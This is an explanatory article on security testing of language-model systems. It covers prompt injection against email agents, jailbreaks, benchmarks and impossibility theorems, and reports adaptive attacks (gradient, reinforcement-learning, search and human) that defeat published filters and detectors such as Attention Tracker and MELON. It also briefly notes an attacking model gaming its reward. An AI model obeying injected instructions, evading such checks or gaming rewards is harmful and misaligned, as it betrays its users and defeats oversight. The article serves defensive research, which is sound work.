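# Security evaluation of AI systems under adversarial inputs

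## What a security test measures

Security evaluation of AI systems tests whether software built on a language model keeps to its rules when someone designs input to make it break them. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in response to text. Most companies that offer one add standing instructions, documents, a memory, tools such as a mail client, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and ordinary code that connects the parts. The AI system includes the model and all these additions, and an attacker can target any part of it.

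Much software testing consists of running a system on the tasks people typically bring to it and counting how often it does them properly. Security testers instead start from a security property, which is a statement about what the system must never do or reveal, whoever supplies the input. They then look for a crafted input (also called an adversarial input), which is one chosen by someone who wants that property to fail.

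### An email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads mail, searches company files and sends messages. An employee asks it to look up a delivery date and send it to a supplier. The code that connects the model to its tools combines the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the employee's request into one text, and passes it to the model. The model responds with a call to the search tool. The code runs the search and adds the documents it finds to the text, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model reads the longer text and writes another tool call containing an address and a message, and the code sends the mail. This assistant is an AI agent under the definition adopted in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), because it perceives its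 surroundings, keeps state over several turns, plans a sequence of actions and changes things through tools.

Outsiders can put text into this system without using the chat box. Anyone who knows the employee's address can send an email with text in the subject line, body or attachment. Suppliers, customers and job applicants wrote some of the documents in the company's files. Tools also return text. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, an outsider's text can remain in them after the conversation ends. Chu describes a document, fetched in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and alters its behavior weeks later in an unrelated session.

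All of this ends up in the same stream of text as the employee's request. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology for the field, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name.

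Three properties matter for the assistant. Confidentiality means it never passes anything from the mailbox or the files to anyone the employee didn't choose as a recipient. Integrity means it never sends, deletes or changes anything the employee didn't ask it to, and no outsider dictates its answers. Availability means no outsider's text can stop it from doing the employee's work. A single attack can break several of these properties. If a stranger's email gets the assistant to forward last year's invoices, the assistant has taken an action the employee didn't request and leaked company data. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals in nearly the same way, but add misuse for systems that generate content, where the attacker wants the system to produce material its owner has tried to block.

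### Reliability and security

The word "never" in those properties makes them hard to test, and a little notation shows why. Let $x$ stand for everything that reaches the system on one occasion and $S(x)$ for what the system then does and writes. Take a property $P$, say confidentiality, and set $P(S(x)) = 1$ if it holds on that occasion and 0 if it fails. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs in ordinary use, the mails that really arrive and the requests that employees really type. Reliability is a probability:

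$$R = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[P(S(x)) = 1\big]$$

Security has no $D$ in it. Let $A_B$ be the set of inputs that an attacker with budget $B$ can find and deliver, where the budget covers money, time, computing power and the number of tries. The system is secure for $P$ against that attacker if

$$P(S(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every } x \in A_B$$

A tester can estimate $R$ by sampling, and more samples give a better estimate. Suppose the assistant handles a million ordinary emails and leaks something on one of them. Its estimated reliability is 99.9999%. But an attacker who finds the wording of that one email can send it to every employee in the company, no matter how rarely it occurs in ordinary use.

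A security test has to limit the attacker's budget, because otherwise almost nothing would count as secure (anyone with unlimited guesses can find a password). Cryptographers define security over all attackers who satisfy some assumption about computing power, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They also warn against setting the budget too low. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours lacks the kind of security found in cryptography, where no existing technology could compute the attack.

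In the email example the attacker writes only part of $x$. The employee's request is ordinary; the mail in the inbox is hostile. So the property that a tester wants mixes both formulas: average over what users ask, and take the worst case over what outsiders can write. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the mathematics of such a mixture for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Let $F_\theta$ be a classifier with weights $\theta$, and let the loss $\ell$ measure how wrong its answer is for an image $x$ with correct label $y$. Standard training picks the weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, a method they take from Madry and colleagues, picks the weights that make the average of the worst losses small:

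$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta)\Big]$$

The attacker here may add a change $\delta$ to the image, but no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, so the set of allowed attacks is clearly defined. Email has no such limit. A stranger may write anything, at any length, so the limits on $A_B$ have to come from a description of the attacker.

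### Describing the attacker

That description, called the threat model, states what the attacker wants, knows and can control, and what resources he has. For the email assistant, the attacker might want the invoices, know the employee's name and which product the company uses, control only the emails he sends, and be able to make a few thousand practice runs on his own copy of the product. A change to any of these changes the test. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried general-purpose attacks on that year's agents and found that side information about the system or the victim helped the attacker only marginally. The attacker's goal mattered more, and attacks rarely worked when it was conspicuously sensitive, such as emailing out an authentication code.

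Two common kinds of attack differ in who is attacking whom. A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, as when an employee talks an assistant into writing malware. A prompt injection consists of instructions from an attacker that the model follows against its user's intent, which makes the user the victim. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction and note that jailbreaks mostly concern content dangerous to the public, while injections hurt particular people by stealing their data or acting in their name.

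A prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system, and indirect when they arrive in content the system reads, such as an email, a file or a web page. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" for cases where a system's primary user adds instructions to the higher-trust ones of the application's designer, for instance to make the assistant print its system prompt. The user is then the attacker, the attack overrides the designer's intent, and the case differs little from a jailbreak. For the email assistant, indirect injection is the greater worry because the attacker needs only an address to write to, not an account.

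What attackers can see of the model also limits them. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With full access to the model (white box), the attacker has its weights, can watch its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output.
- With outputs and scores (black box with logits), the attacker can send any input and gets back the numerical score the model assigns to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A search can use the scores to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.
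- With outputs only (black box, generation only), the attacker sees the finished text and no more.

The sender of a hostile email may have less access than any of these, because the reply goes to the employee. This offers limited protection, since attackers can practice on another model. Vassilev and colleagues report that some attack strings found with full access to an openly released model also work on closed ones. A cautious tester therefore assumes a more capable attacker than the typical criminal. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has ample computing power and knows the system's design, a convention they credit to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs.

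### From attacks to a number

After defining a threat model, a tester still has to choose the attacks. A static test set is a list of attacks fixed before anyone built or saw the defense under test. It takes little effort to run, and everybody can use the same one. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense. The attacker studies how the filter or the training works and changes approach when something fails. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of what searching for attacks adds even when no special defense is in place. (Red-teaming is testing by playing the attacker.) On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the paper's search program found 47 validated vulnerabilities, while attacks from templates found 18 with the same number of queries. The researchers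 built both the program and the scoring method themselves, which is a reason for some caution about the exact ratio.

The usual result of either kind of test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases in which the attack succeeds according to a judge. The judge is whatever decides the matter: a person, a program or another model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the rate for a forbidden behavior $y$, an attack method $g$ that generates test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and a target model $f$:

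$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's output, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if not. The formula treats the model as giving one fixed output per input.

An ASR is an average over the cases tested, whereas security is a claim about every input in $A_B$. Any genuine success inside the threat model refutes that claim, however low the ASR. An ASR of zero does not prove the claim; it shows only that these attacks, run this way, did not work. Nasr and colleagues accept that an experiment cannot prove a defense robust, and that the most testers can do is try hard to break it and fail. Testers can, however, move the average toward the worst case. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes run several attacks and count a case as lost if any one of them succeeds,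 which approximates an attacker who picks the best attack for each case. ASR@N, the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds, does something similar for repeated attempts.

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo, a suite that tests agents in simulated workplaces. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. Its Workspace environment, which has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, is close to the email assistant. The 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals in Workspace make up 240 of the cases. The attack text is placed where an outsider could have written it, such as the body of an email, and a program checks afterwards whether, for example, the agent sent the forbidden message. Researchers still use and extend the suite. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives its size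 as over 900 combinations, and the experiments in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covered 13 models from six providers.

HarmBench tests jailbreaks using a set of 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 involving images. The HarmBench paper compared 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses on this set. A hundred of the behaviors come with supporting context, such as a profile of a named person. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), such realistic context makes jailbreaks substantially more successful.

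ASR alone can make a bad system look good. An assistant that never sends mail will never leak data by mail, but it would be of little use. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore also report how many user tasks an agent completes with no attack present, and in how many security cases it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The second figure roughly measures availability. They found that the more capable 2024 models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often fail at the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions. For filters, the corresponding measure is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks.

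### History: image classifiers, 2013 to 2020

Researchers were calling for adaptive attacks before today's language models existed. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues described adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. For images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Over the following years, researchers proposed many defenses and others kept breaking them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference for 2018, all of which were claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, which left the attacker's usual search without a useful direction to follow. The search failed even though the adversarial examples still existed. Using attacks built to get around this, they defeated six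 of the seven completely and the other in part. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They then defeated all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure can replace this work, because each defense needs an attack fitted to it. Five years later Nasr and colleagues found that most research on language-model defenses had gone back to fixed lists and generic attacks, and they broke 12 such defenses with adaptive ones.

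## Why properties that hold in ordinary use fail under crafted inputs

Properties that hold in ordinary use can fail under attack partly for statistical reasons, and partly because of how language models read text and how defenses learn to recognize attacks. Several research groups have also tried to prove that some failures are unavoidable, but their results are narrower than they sound.

### Tests sample, attackers search

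Suppose the company puts a filter in front of its email assistant, and the filter misses 1 hostile email in 1,000. A tester tries it on 1,000 hostile emails drawn at random from a very large collection. The filter would catch all of them in about 37% of such tests ($0.999^{1000}$). In most of the others, it would miss one or two, and the tester would report a detection rate of roughly 99.9%.

An attacker with his own copy of the filter can run the same experiment, except that he keeps whatever gets through. After $N$ independent tries, the chance that he has at least one working email is

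$$1 - 0.999^{N}$$

which comes to 63% for 1,000 tries and 95% for 3,000. From then on he sends only that email. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, it now misses 100% of his attacks. The tester's 99.9% was accurate for emails drawn from the collection, but the attacker has stopped drawing from it.

Blocking a single hostile email once somebody notices it doesn't help much. If there are a trillion ways to word the hostile request and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of them, a billion wordings get through, and the attacker can look for another.

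The filter helps against an attacker who can't test emails against it beforehand. That attacker has to send about 1,000 real emails for each success, and the company may well notice the first few hundred. The same miss rate can therefore be a minor problem or a serious one, depending on the threat model.

Trying emails blindly is also slow. If each attempt gets a score, an attacker can keep the changes that help and discard the rest. One widely used program that does this, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to pick promising replacements for individual tokens, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues say it usually takes 500 rounds of 512 queries each, about 256,000 queries, to produce 20 tokens of attack text. The attacker only has to run this search once.

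### Instructions and data in one stream

Companies want such filters because the employee's request and a stranger's text reach the model in one stream, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart on its own. A developer can put markers around an email and write that everything between them is only information, but the markers and the warning are tokens too. Like all other tokens, they affect the output through what the model learned in training, and no separate mechanism stops the model from acting on a sentence that came from the email.

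In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues show a model following an instruction in its data with no attacker present. They set up Phi-3-medium as an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it for a summary. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked for a confirmation, and the model called the function that sends mail.

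To measure the problem, they take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a probe $x$, which is a short instruction unrelated to the task. They write $g(a, b)$ for the model's distribution of answers when $a$ arrives as instruction and $b$ as data. The separation score compares what happens when the probe sits in one place or the other:

$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)$$

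Here $p$ is the distribution of test items and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two distributions differ. A model that joined its two inputs into one would give the same answers whichever input contained the probe and score 0, while a model that carried out the probe only when it came as an instruction would answer very differently and score high.

Nobody can compute this directly because it involves every answer the model might give. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear otherwise. In one item, the model's task is to judge whether a piece of business news is positive or negative, but the news also contains a request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has followed the request in the data. Among the items where the model gives the word when the probe is in its instructions, the practical score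 is the share where it does *not* give the word when the probe is in the data.

On 9,160 such items, the nine models tested scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B), so even the best answered more than a quarter of the misplaced questions. Larger or newer models in a family tended to do worse. GPT-3.5 scored 56.6% and GPT-4 only 20.8%, possibly because a more capable model can both do the task and answer the misplaced question.

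They then tried to fix this by rewording the instructions. This raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped write the test items, which may have inflated its score, and it still obeyed instructions in the data in hundreds of cases. The seven open models gained much less from rewording, rising from 37.5% to 52.6% on average. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behavior, raised those seven to 95.5%. But it also reduced how often they followed the probe when it was a real instruction, from 67.8% to 50.0% on average and from 83.3% to 16.5% for Llama-2.

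These models are from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The experiment also put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, which is a little unfair to models trained to do what users ask. A newer score from the same test would still be an average over a sample of harmless probes that no one optimized, so even if a model scored 98%, an attacker could search for the remaining 2%.

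Databases had a very similar problem with SQL injection, which prepared statements largely solved. The attack worked because programs built each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. With a prepared statement, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses the command and separates instructions from values before it fills in the placeholder, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value.

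Software can separate SQL commands from data because SQL has a grammar, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A parser can determine exactly where a command ends. English has no grammar of that kind, and a language model has no step after which a sentence can only be data. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction also depends on the request. If an employee tells the model to "do whatever Anna asks in her last email", Anna's sentences are instructions.

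None of the models Zverev and colleagues tested had a dedicated mechanism for the separation, and training one in made the models much less useful. That is a serious problem for the email assistant. Narisetty and colleagues go further, concluding that nobody can enforce the separation inside the model, so it has to happen outside. The measurements don't establish this. Zverev and colleagues say that experiments can't prove existing techniques incapable of enforcing the separation, and they hope for new model architectures.

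### Cues that an attacker can remove

If a model can't distinguish its instructions from injected ones, a company may add a detector to catch injections before the model acts on them. Developers usually build one by collecting attacks and harmless texts and training a program to tell them apart. The program learns whatever features best separate the two groups, such as a phrase common in attacks or an abrupt change of subject. But a feature can appear in nearly every collected attack without being what makes the attack work. An attacker can then remove that feature and evade the detector with an attack that still works.

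Attention Tracker is a good test of this because it detects injections from the model's attention rather than from the wording of the input. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens while computing the next one. When an injection succeeds, the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to the injected one, and Attention Tracker scores that shift.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested Attention Tracker on two benchmarks, using a fixed attack that combines several familiar tricks. OpenPromptInjection covers seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, and MMLU-PI consists of multiple-choice exam questions. Their measures included the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless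 text. On both benchmarks, Attention Tracker reached an AUC of 1.00, a perfect ranking, and raised no false alarms. Yet it missed 69% of the attacks on MMLU-PI, compared with none on OpenPromptInjection.

Both results can be true because a detector can rank every attack above every harmless text and still miss attacks. In use, it needs a cutoff, and only texts that score above the cutoff count as attacks. Suppose harmless texts score between 1 and 2, attacks score between 5 and 9, and the developer sets the cutoff at 4. On a new kind of text, the harmless ones still score between 1 and 2, but the attacks now score between 3 and 5, mostly below 4. The ranking is still perfect, but most of the attacks get through. The subject matter had changed, but no one had yet adapted anything to the detector.

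Jia and colleagues then adapted the attack, using GCG to search for text that would both get a harmless-looking score from Attention Tracker and make the model give the attacker's answer. When GCG could alter only the separator, the text between the genuine data and the injected instruction, the detector missed 66% of attacks on OpenPromptInjection and all of them on MMLU-PI. When GCG could also alter the injected instruction, the miss rate on OpenPromptInjection rose to 96%. Every text that got past the detector also made the model give the attacker's answer.

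Their explanation closely fits the account of removable cues. The search had replaced some words in the injected instruction so that the text no longer seemed to contain a clear instruction, but the model still obeyed it. The experiment was small, with 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the attacker had full access to it. The experiment shows that an attack can still work after the cue is removed, but not what miss rate to expect against an outsider who can't see inside the system.

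Later tests of the same detector, Attention Tracker, gave quite different results. *LongPIBench* (2026), which uses long documents, a different attack and an 8-billion-parameter model, found that it missed between 0% and 21% of attacks, depending on the task. Other detectors in that comparison missed either none or all of them. In *PIArena* (2026), Attention Tracker let no attack through on questions about research papers. But the system's usefulness with no attack present also fell to zero, from 0.28 without a defense, which suggests that the detector was flagging clean papers too. It let through most attacks on exam questions but apparently blocked everything on research papers, so its cutoff doesn't transfer between these tasks.

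The pattern isn't limited to attention. *PromptSleuth* (2025) tested a trained detector called DataSentinel, which made no errors when the attacks resembled those in existing datasets. The paper reports that when the attacks were of new kinds, DataSentinel missed 55% of them and wrongly flagged 40% of harmless inputs. *PromptSleuth* also proposes its own detector, so its researchers had some incentive to find fault with older ones, but the result points the same way as Jia and colleagues' findings.

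### What the theorems prove

This leaves open whether anyone could build a model or filter that doesn't fail. Several papers claim to prove that, in one sense or another, nobody can. The proofs may well be correct, but whether they apply to a particular product depends on whether it meets their assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model $\mathbb{P}$ as a blend of two text generators, one that misbehaves and one that behaves:

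$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Safety training makes the bad share $\alpha$ small without making it zero. A prompt $s$ then acts as evidence about which generator is at work, and by Bayes' rule the weight on the bad one becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}}$$

A prompt that the bad generator would write far more readily than the good one pushes this weight toward 1. Suppose the two never become too alike, so that each further sentence typical of the bad generator raises the logarithm of the odds in its favor by at least $\beta$ on average. Suppose also that the bad generator's average behavior, on a scale from −1 (worst) to 1, stays at or below some negative level $\gamma$ after any prompt. Then there is a prompt that brings the whole model below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

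$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\Big)$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and $\beta$ at 5, this gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. That value of $\beta$ is the low end of what Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Making the bad share a thousand times smaller adds only about 1.4 sentences, as does drawing 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one.

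One can always split a model into a worse part and a better part, but the theorem applies only if the worse part stays bad after every possible prompt. The common summary, that a prompt exists for any behavior whose probability isn't zero, omits this condition. A model that reliably refused after reading several nasty sentences would have no such part, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Whether real models have one is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract the bad part from Llama 2, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to misbehave and used its text as the prompt. The original model began to misbehave after about three sentences, much as the formula predicts. That is decent evidence for that model and the fairly mild behaviors they tried. The theorem also assumes a bare model and an attacker who can write the whole prompt, and it guarantees only that the next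 sentence is bad. It doesn't cover systems that filter prompts or limit their length.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can't catch every harmful prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. The attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices behind an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough computing time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

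Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists if time-lock puzzles do. Their theoretical model searches its prompts for puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they concede that this behavior may be contrived. They reply, fairly, that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real thefts. But their broader conclusion, that no filter outside a model can make it safe, doesn't follow for a model that has never learned to open such puzzles. They prove a similar result for output filters, but note that the problem is trivial whenever harm is easy to recognize. For the email assistant it sometimes is, because a filter can check whether an address is on the list of permitted recipients.

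*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a defense that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them. The paper assumes that similar prompts get similar rewrites, that safe prompts pass through unchanged, and that any prompt can be turned into any other through a continuous series of small changes. If each prompt has a danger score and scores below 0.5 count as safe, the defense leaves prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and so on unchanged. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave some prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, so not every output scores below 0.5.

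The guaranteed failure is modest, since a prompt at exactly 0.5 isn't above the line. To show that some prompts remain truly unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply near the line, faster than the rewriting can reduce it. Because text comes in separate tokens, they draw a continuous surface through the real prompts, so the guaranteed failure may fall at a point that isn't a prompt anyone could type. The theorem also assumes that the defense makes no abrupt jumps, but a filter that simply rejects a suspicious email does make one. They list blocklists, yes-or-no classifiers and output filters among the defenses the theorem doesn't cover.

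A fourth result comes from the theory of computation. A rule is decidable if some program can always work out, in finite time, whether a given text breaks it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect output filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable. "Never write this phrase" is decidable, but "Never write a program that does harm when someone runs it" is not decidable in general, and every filter for it will make infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes can still be very rare among all possible texts. Amer and colleagues note that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error, and that a perfect filter remains possible in principle when outputs have a maximum length, as they do in any actual product.

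These theorems rule out any guarantee that the kinds of defense they cover will always work. A company can't use them to calculate how often its assistant will fail or how much work an attacker must do to make it fail, so someone has to measure these by attacking the product.

### When code decides

Some properties don't fail in any of these ways. Suppose the company removes the tool that sends mail. A stranger's email may still persuade the model to write a call to that tool, but the surrounding code has nothing to run, so no mail goes out. Searching for a better wording doesn't help an attacker, because the tool is missing whatever the wording. The protection holds even if the model confuses instructions with data, and it doesn't depend on a cue that an attacker could remove. A theorem about what a model can be made to *say* doesn't apply to what the code can do. Amer and colleagues reach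 the same conclusion from theory, arguing that a monitor that can see and stop every action of a running program can enforce a list of forbidden actions without error.

The property has to be about the assistant's actions, though, and has to cover all of them. Without the email-sending tool, the assistant can still give the employee a false summary, and if it can create calendar invitations, it can still put the invoice figures in one and invite an outsider. Removing the tool also means the employee has to send her own mail.

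## Adaptive attacks and what they found

If the company keeps the tool that sends mail, it has to rely on the model and its filters to stop strangers from misusing the tool. The company needs adaptive attacks to find out how well these defenses work.

### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each one by trying it on the system, selects the most promising, and updates the method used to produce the next batch. Suppose a tester wants the email assistant to forward last year's invoices to an outsider. The assistant ignores the first hostile email, so that email scores 1 out of 10. After reading the second, the assistant opens the invoice folder but sends nothing, so the second email scores 5. The tester drops the first email and writes variations on the second.

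A plain yes or no wouldn't separate these two emails, so the score has to register partial progress.

Attackers run this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, a language model that rewrites earlier attempts, or people. A gradient attack such as GCG needs the model's weights. It treats text as continuous, and rounding the result to real tokens can lose the improvement. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable and used one against only one of the 12 defenses they tested. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that gradients also can't pass through an agent's tool calls. According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the attack strings tend to be gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can easily catch.

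In reinforcement learning, the attacker is itself a language model, and its weights change as it learns which inputs work. For each case it writes a group of candidates, and candidate $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, compares that reward with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes candidates with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every candidate fails and earns 0, the attacker learns nothing, so graded rewards help. Against several defenses, Nasr and colleagues rewarded their attacker according to the probability the target model assigned to the wanted output, which requires access to the model's scores as well as its text. Training takes tens of thousands of queries in many cases, according to *AutoPI* (2026). The attacker can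 also learn to earn rewards without a successful attack. In one experiment, it learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target model likely to echo it, which earned a high reward but provided no evidence about the defense.

A search attack doesn't change the attacking model's weights and needs only the target system's outputs. Nasr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read earlier attempts along with the system's responses and write eight new candidates at a time. A second model rated each candidate from 1 to 10. The program grouped candidates by length and diversity and kept the best in each group, so that copies of one good idea wouldn't crowd out other ideas. The attack could make up to 800 queries per case but usually stopped improving after 100 or 200. Results varied a lot from run to run, and the researchers noticed no strategy that people hadn't already written about.

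Human attackers need the least access, only a text box and a view of what the agent does. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and gave more points for shorter attacks to encourage new ideas. But human testers vary widely in skill, and experts are expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defense that turns text into images, seven experts spent 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. Of the 2,894 attack strategies they submitted, 386 worked on at least one model, or about $52 per working strategy.

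### Twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, chose 12 defenses of four kinds:

- Prompting defenses add words to the model's input. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a computed string of text meant to block jailbreaks.
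- Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this against jailbreaks, StruQ and MetaSecAlign against injections.
- Filters screen text with a separate classifier. The four here are Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defenses run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, and raises an alarm if it fails to. MELON compares two runs of the same agent.

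They tested eight of these defenses on 80 AgentDojo cases, using both the suite's standard fixed attack and their own search. The table shows attack success rates for two underlying models and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with Gemini when not under attack. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, so its row has only one pair of attack results.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
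|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| MetaSecAlign (own model) | 73% | 5% | 96% | – | – |

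Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching barely protected Gemini. Nasr and colleagues summarize the two defenses' attack success rates as being as low as 1% under fixed attacks and above 95% under search. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed attack. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and search raised it to 96%.

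The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a tester who ran only that attack would have learned nothing about the defenses. Search broke the undefended model in 75% of cases; Spotlighting lowered this to 47% and PIGuard to 49%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that models with prompting defenses are no more robust than models with no defense, which fits the Gemini results much better than the GPT-5 Mini results. However, these figures come from one run of a search whose results vary between runs.

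PIGuard held up best with Gemini, at 71%, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a rate few companies would accept from an email assistant.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the data rather than the user, so MELON blocks it. On Llama 3.3 70B, search got past this defense in 76% of cases without any information about MELON, because some attacks happened to trigger the forbidden call only in the first run. Nasr and colleagues then described MELON to the attacking model, which soon began writing instructions that applied only when the agent wasn't summarizing. The ASR rose to 95%.

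The other four defenses did no better. Against RPO, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases and the gradient attack in 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in 100% of cases against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. Against DataSentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one the user set, such as looking for spam instead of judging a text's mood. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defense.

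The competition's participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. They found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Most submissions failed, but the success rate per submission doesn't reliably measure a defense's strength. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. The filter is very unlikely to have made attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who was attacking and how much practice they had.

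The competition and the search shared 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of these, and the participants together broke all of them. That comparison favors the humans somewhat, because hundreds of people could try a scenario while the search was run once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

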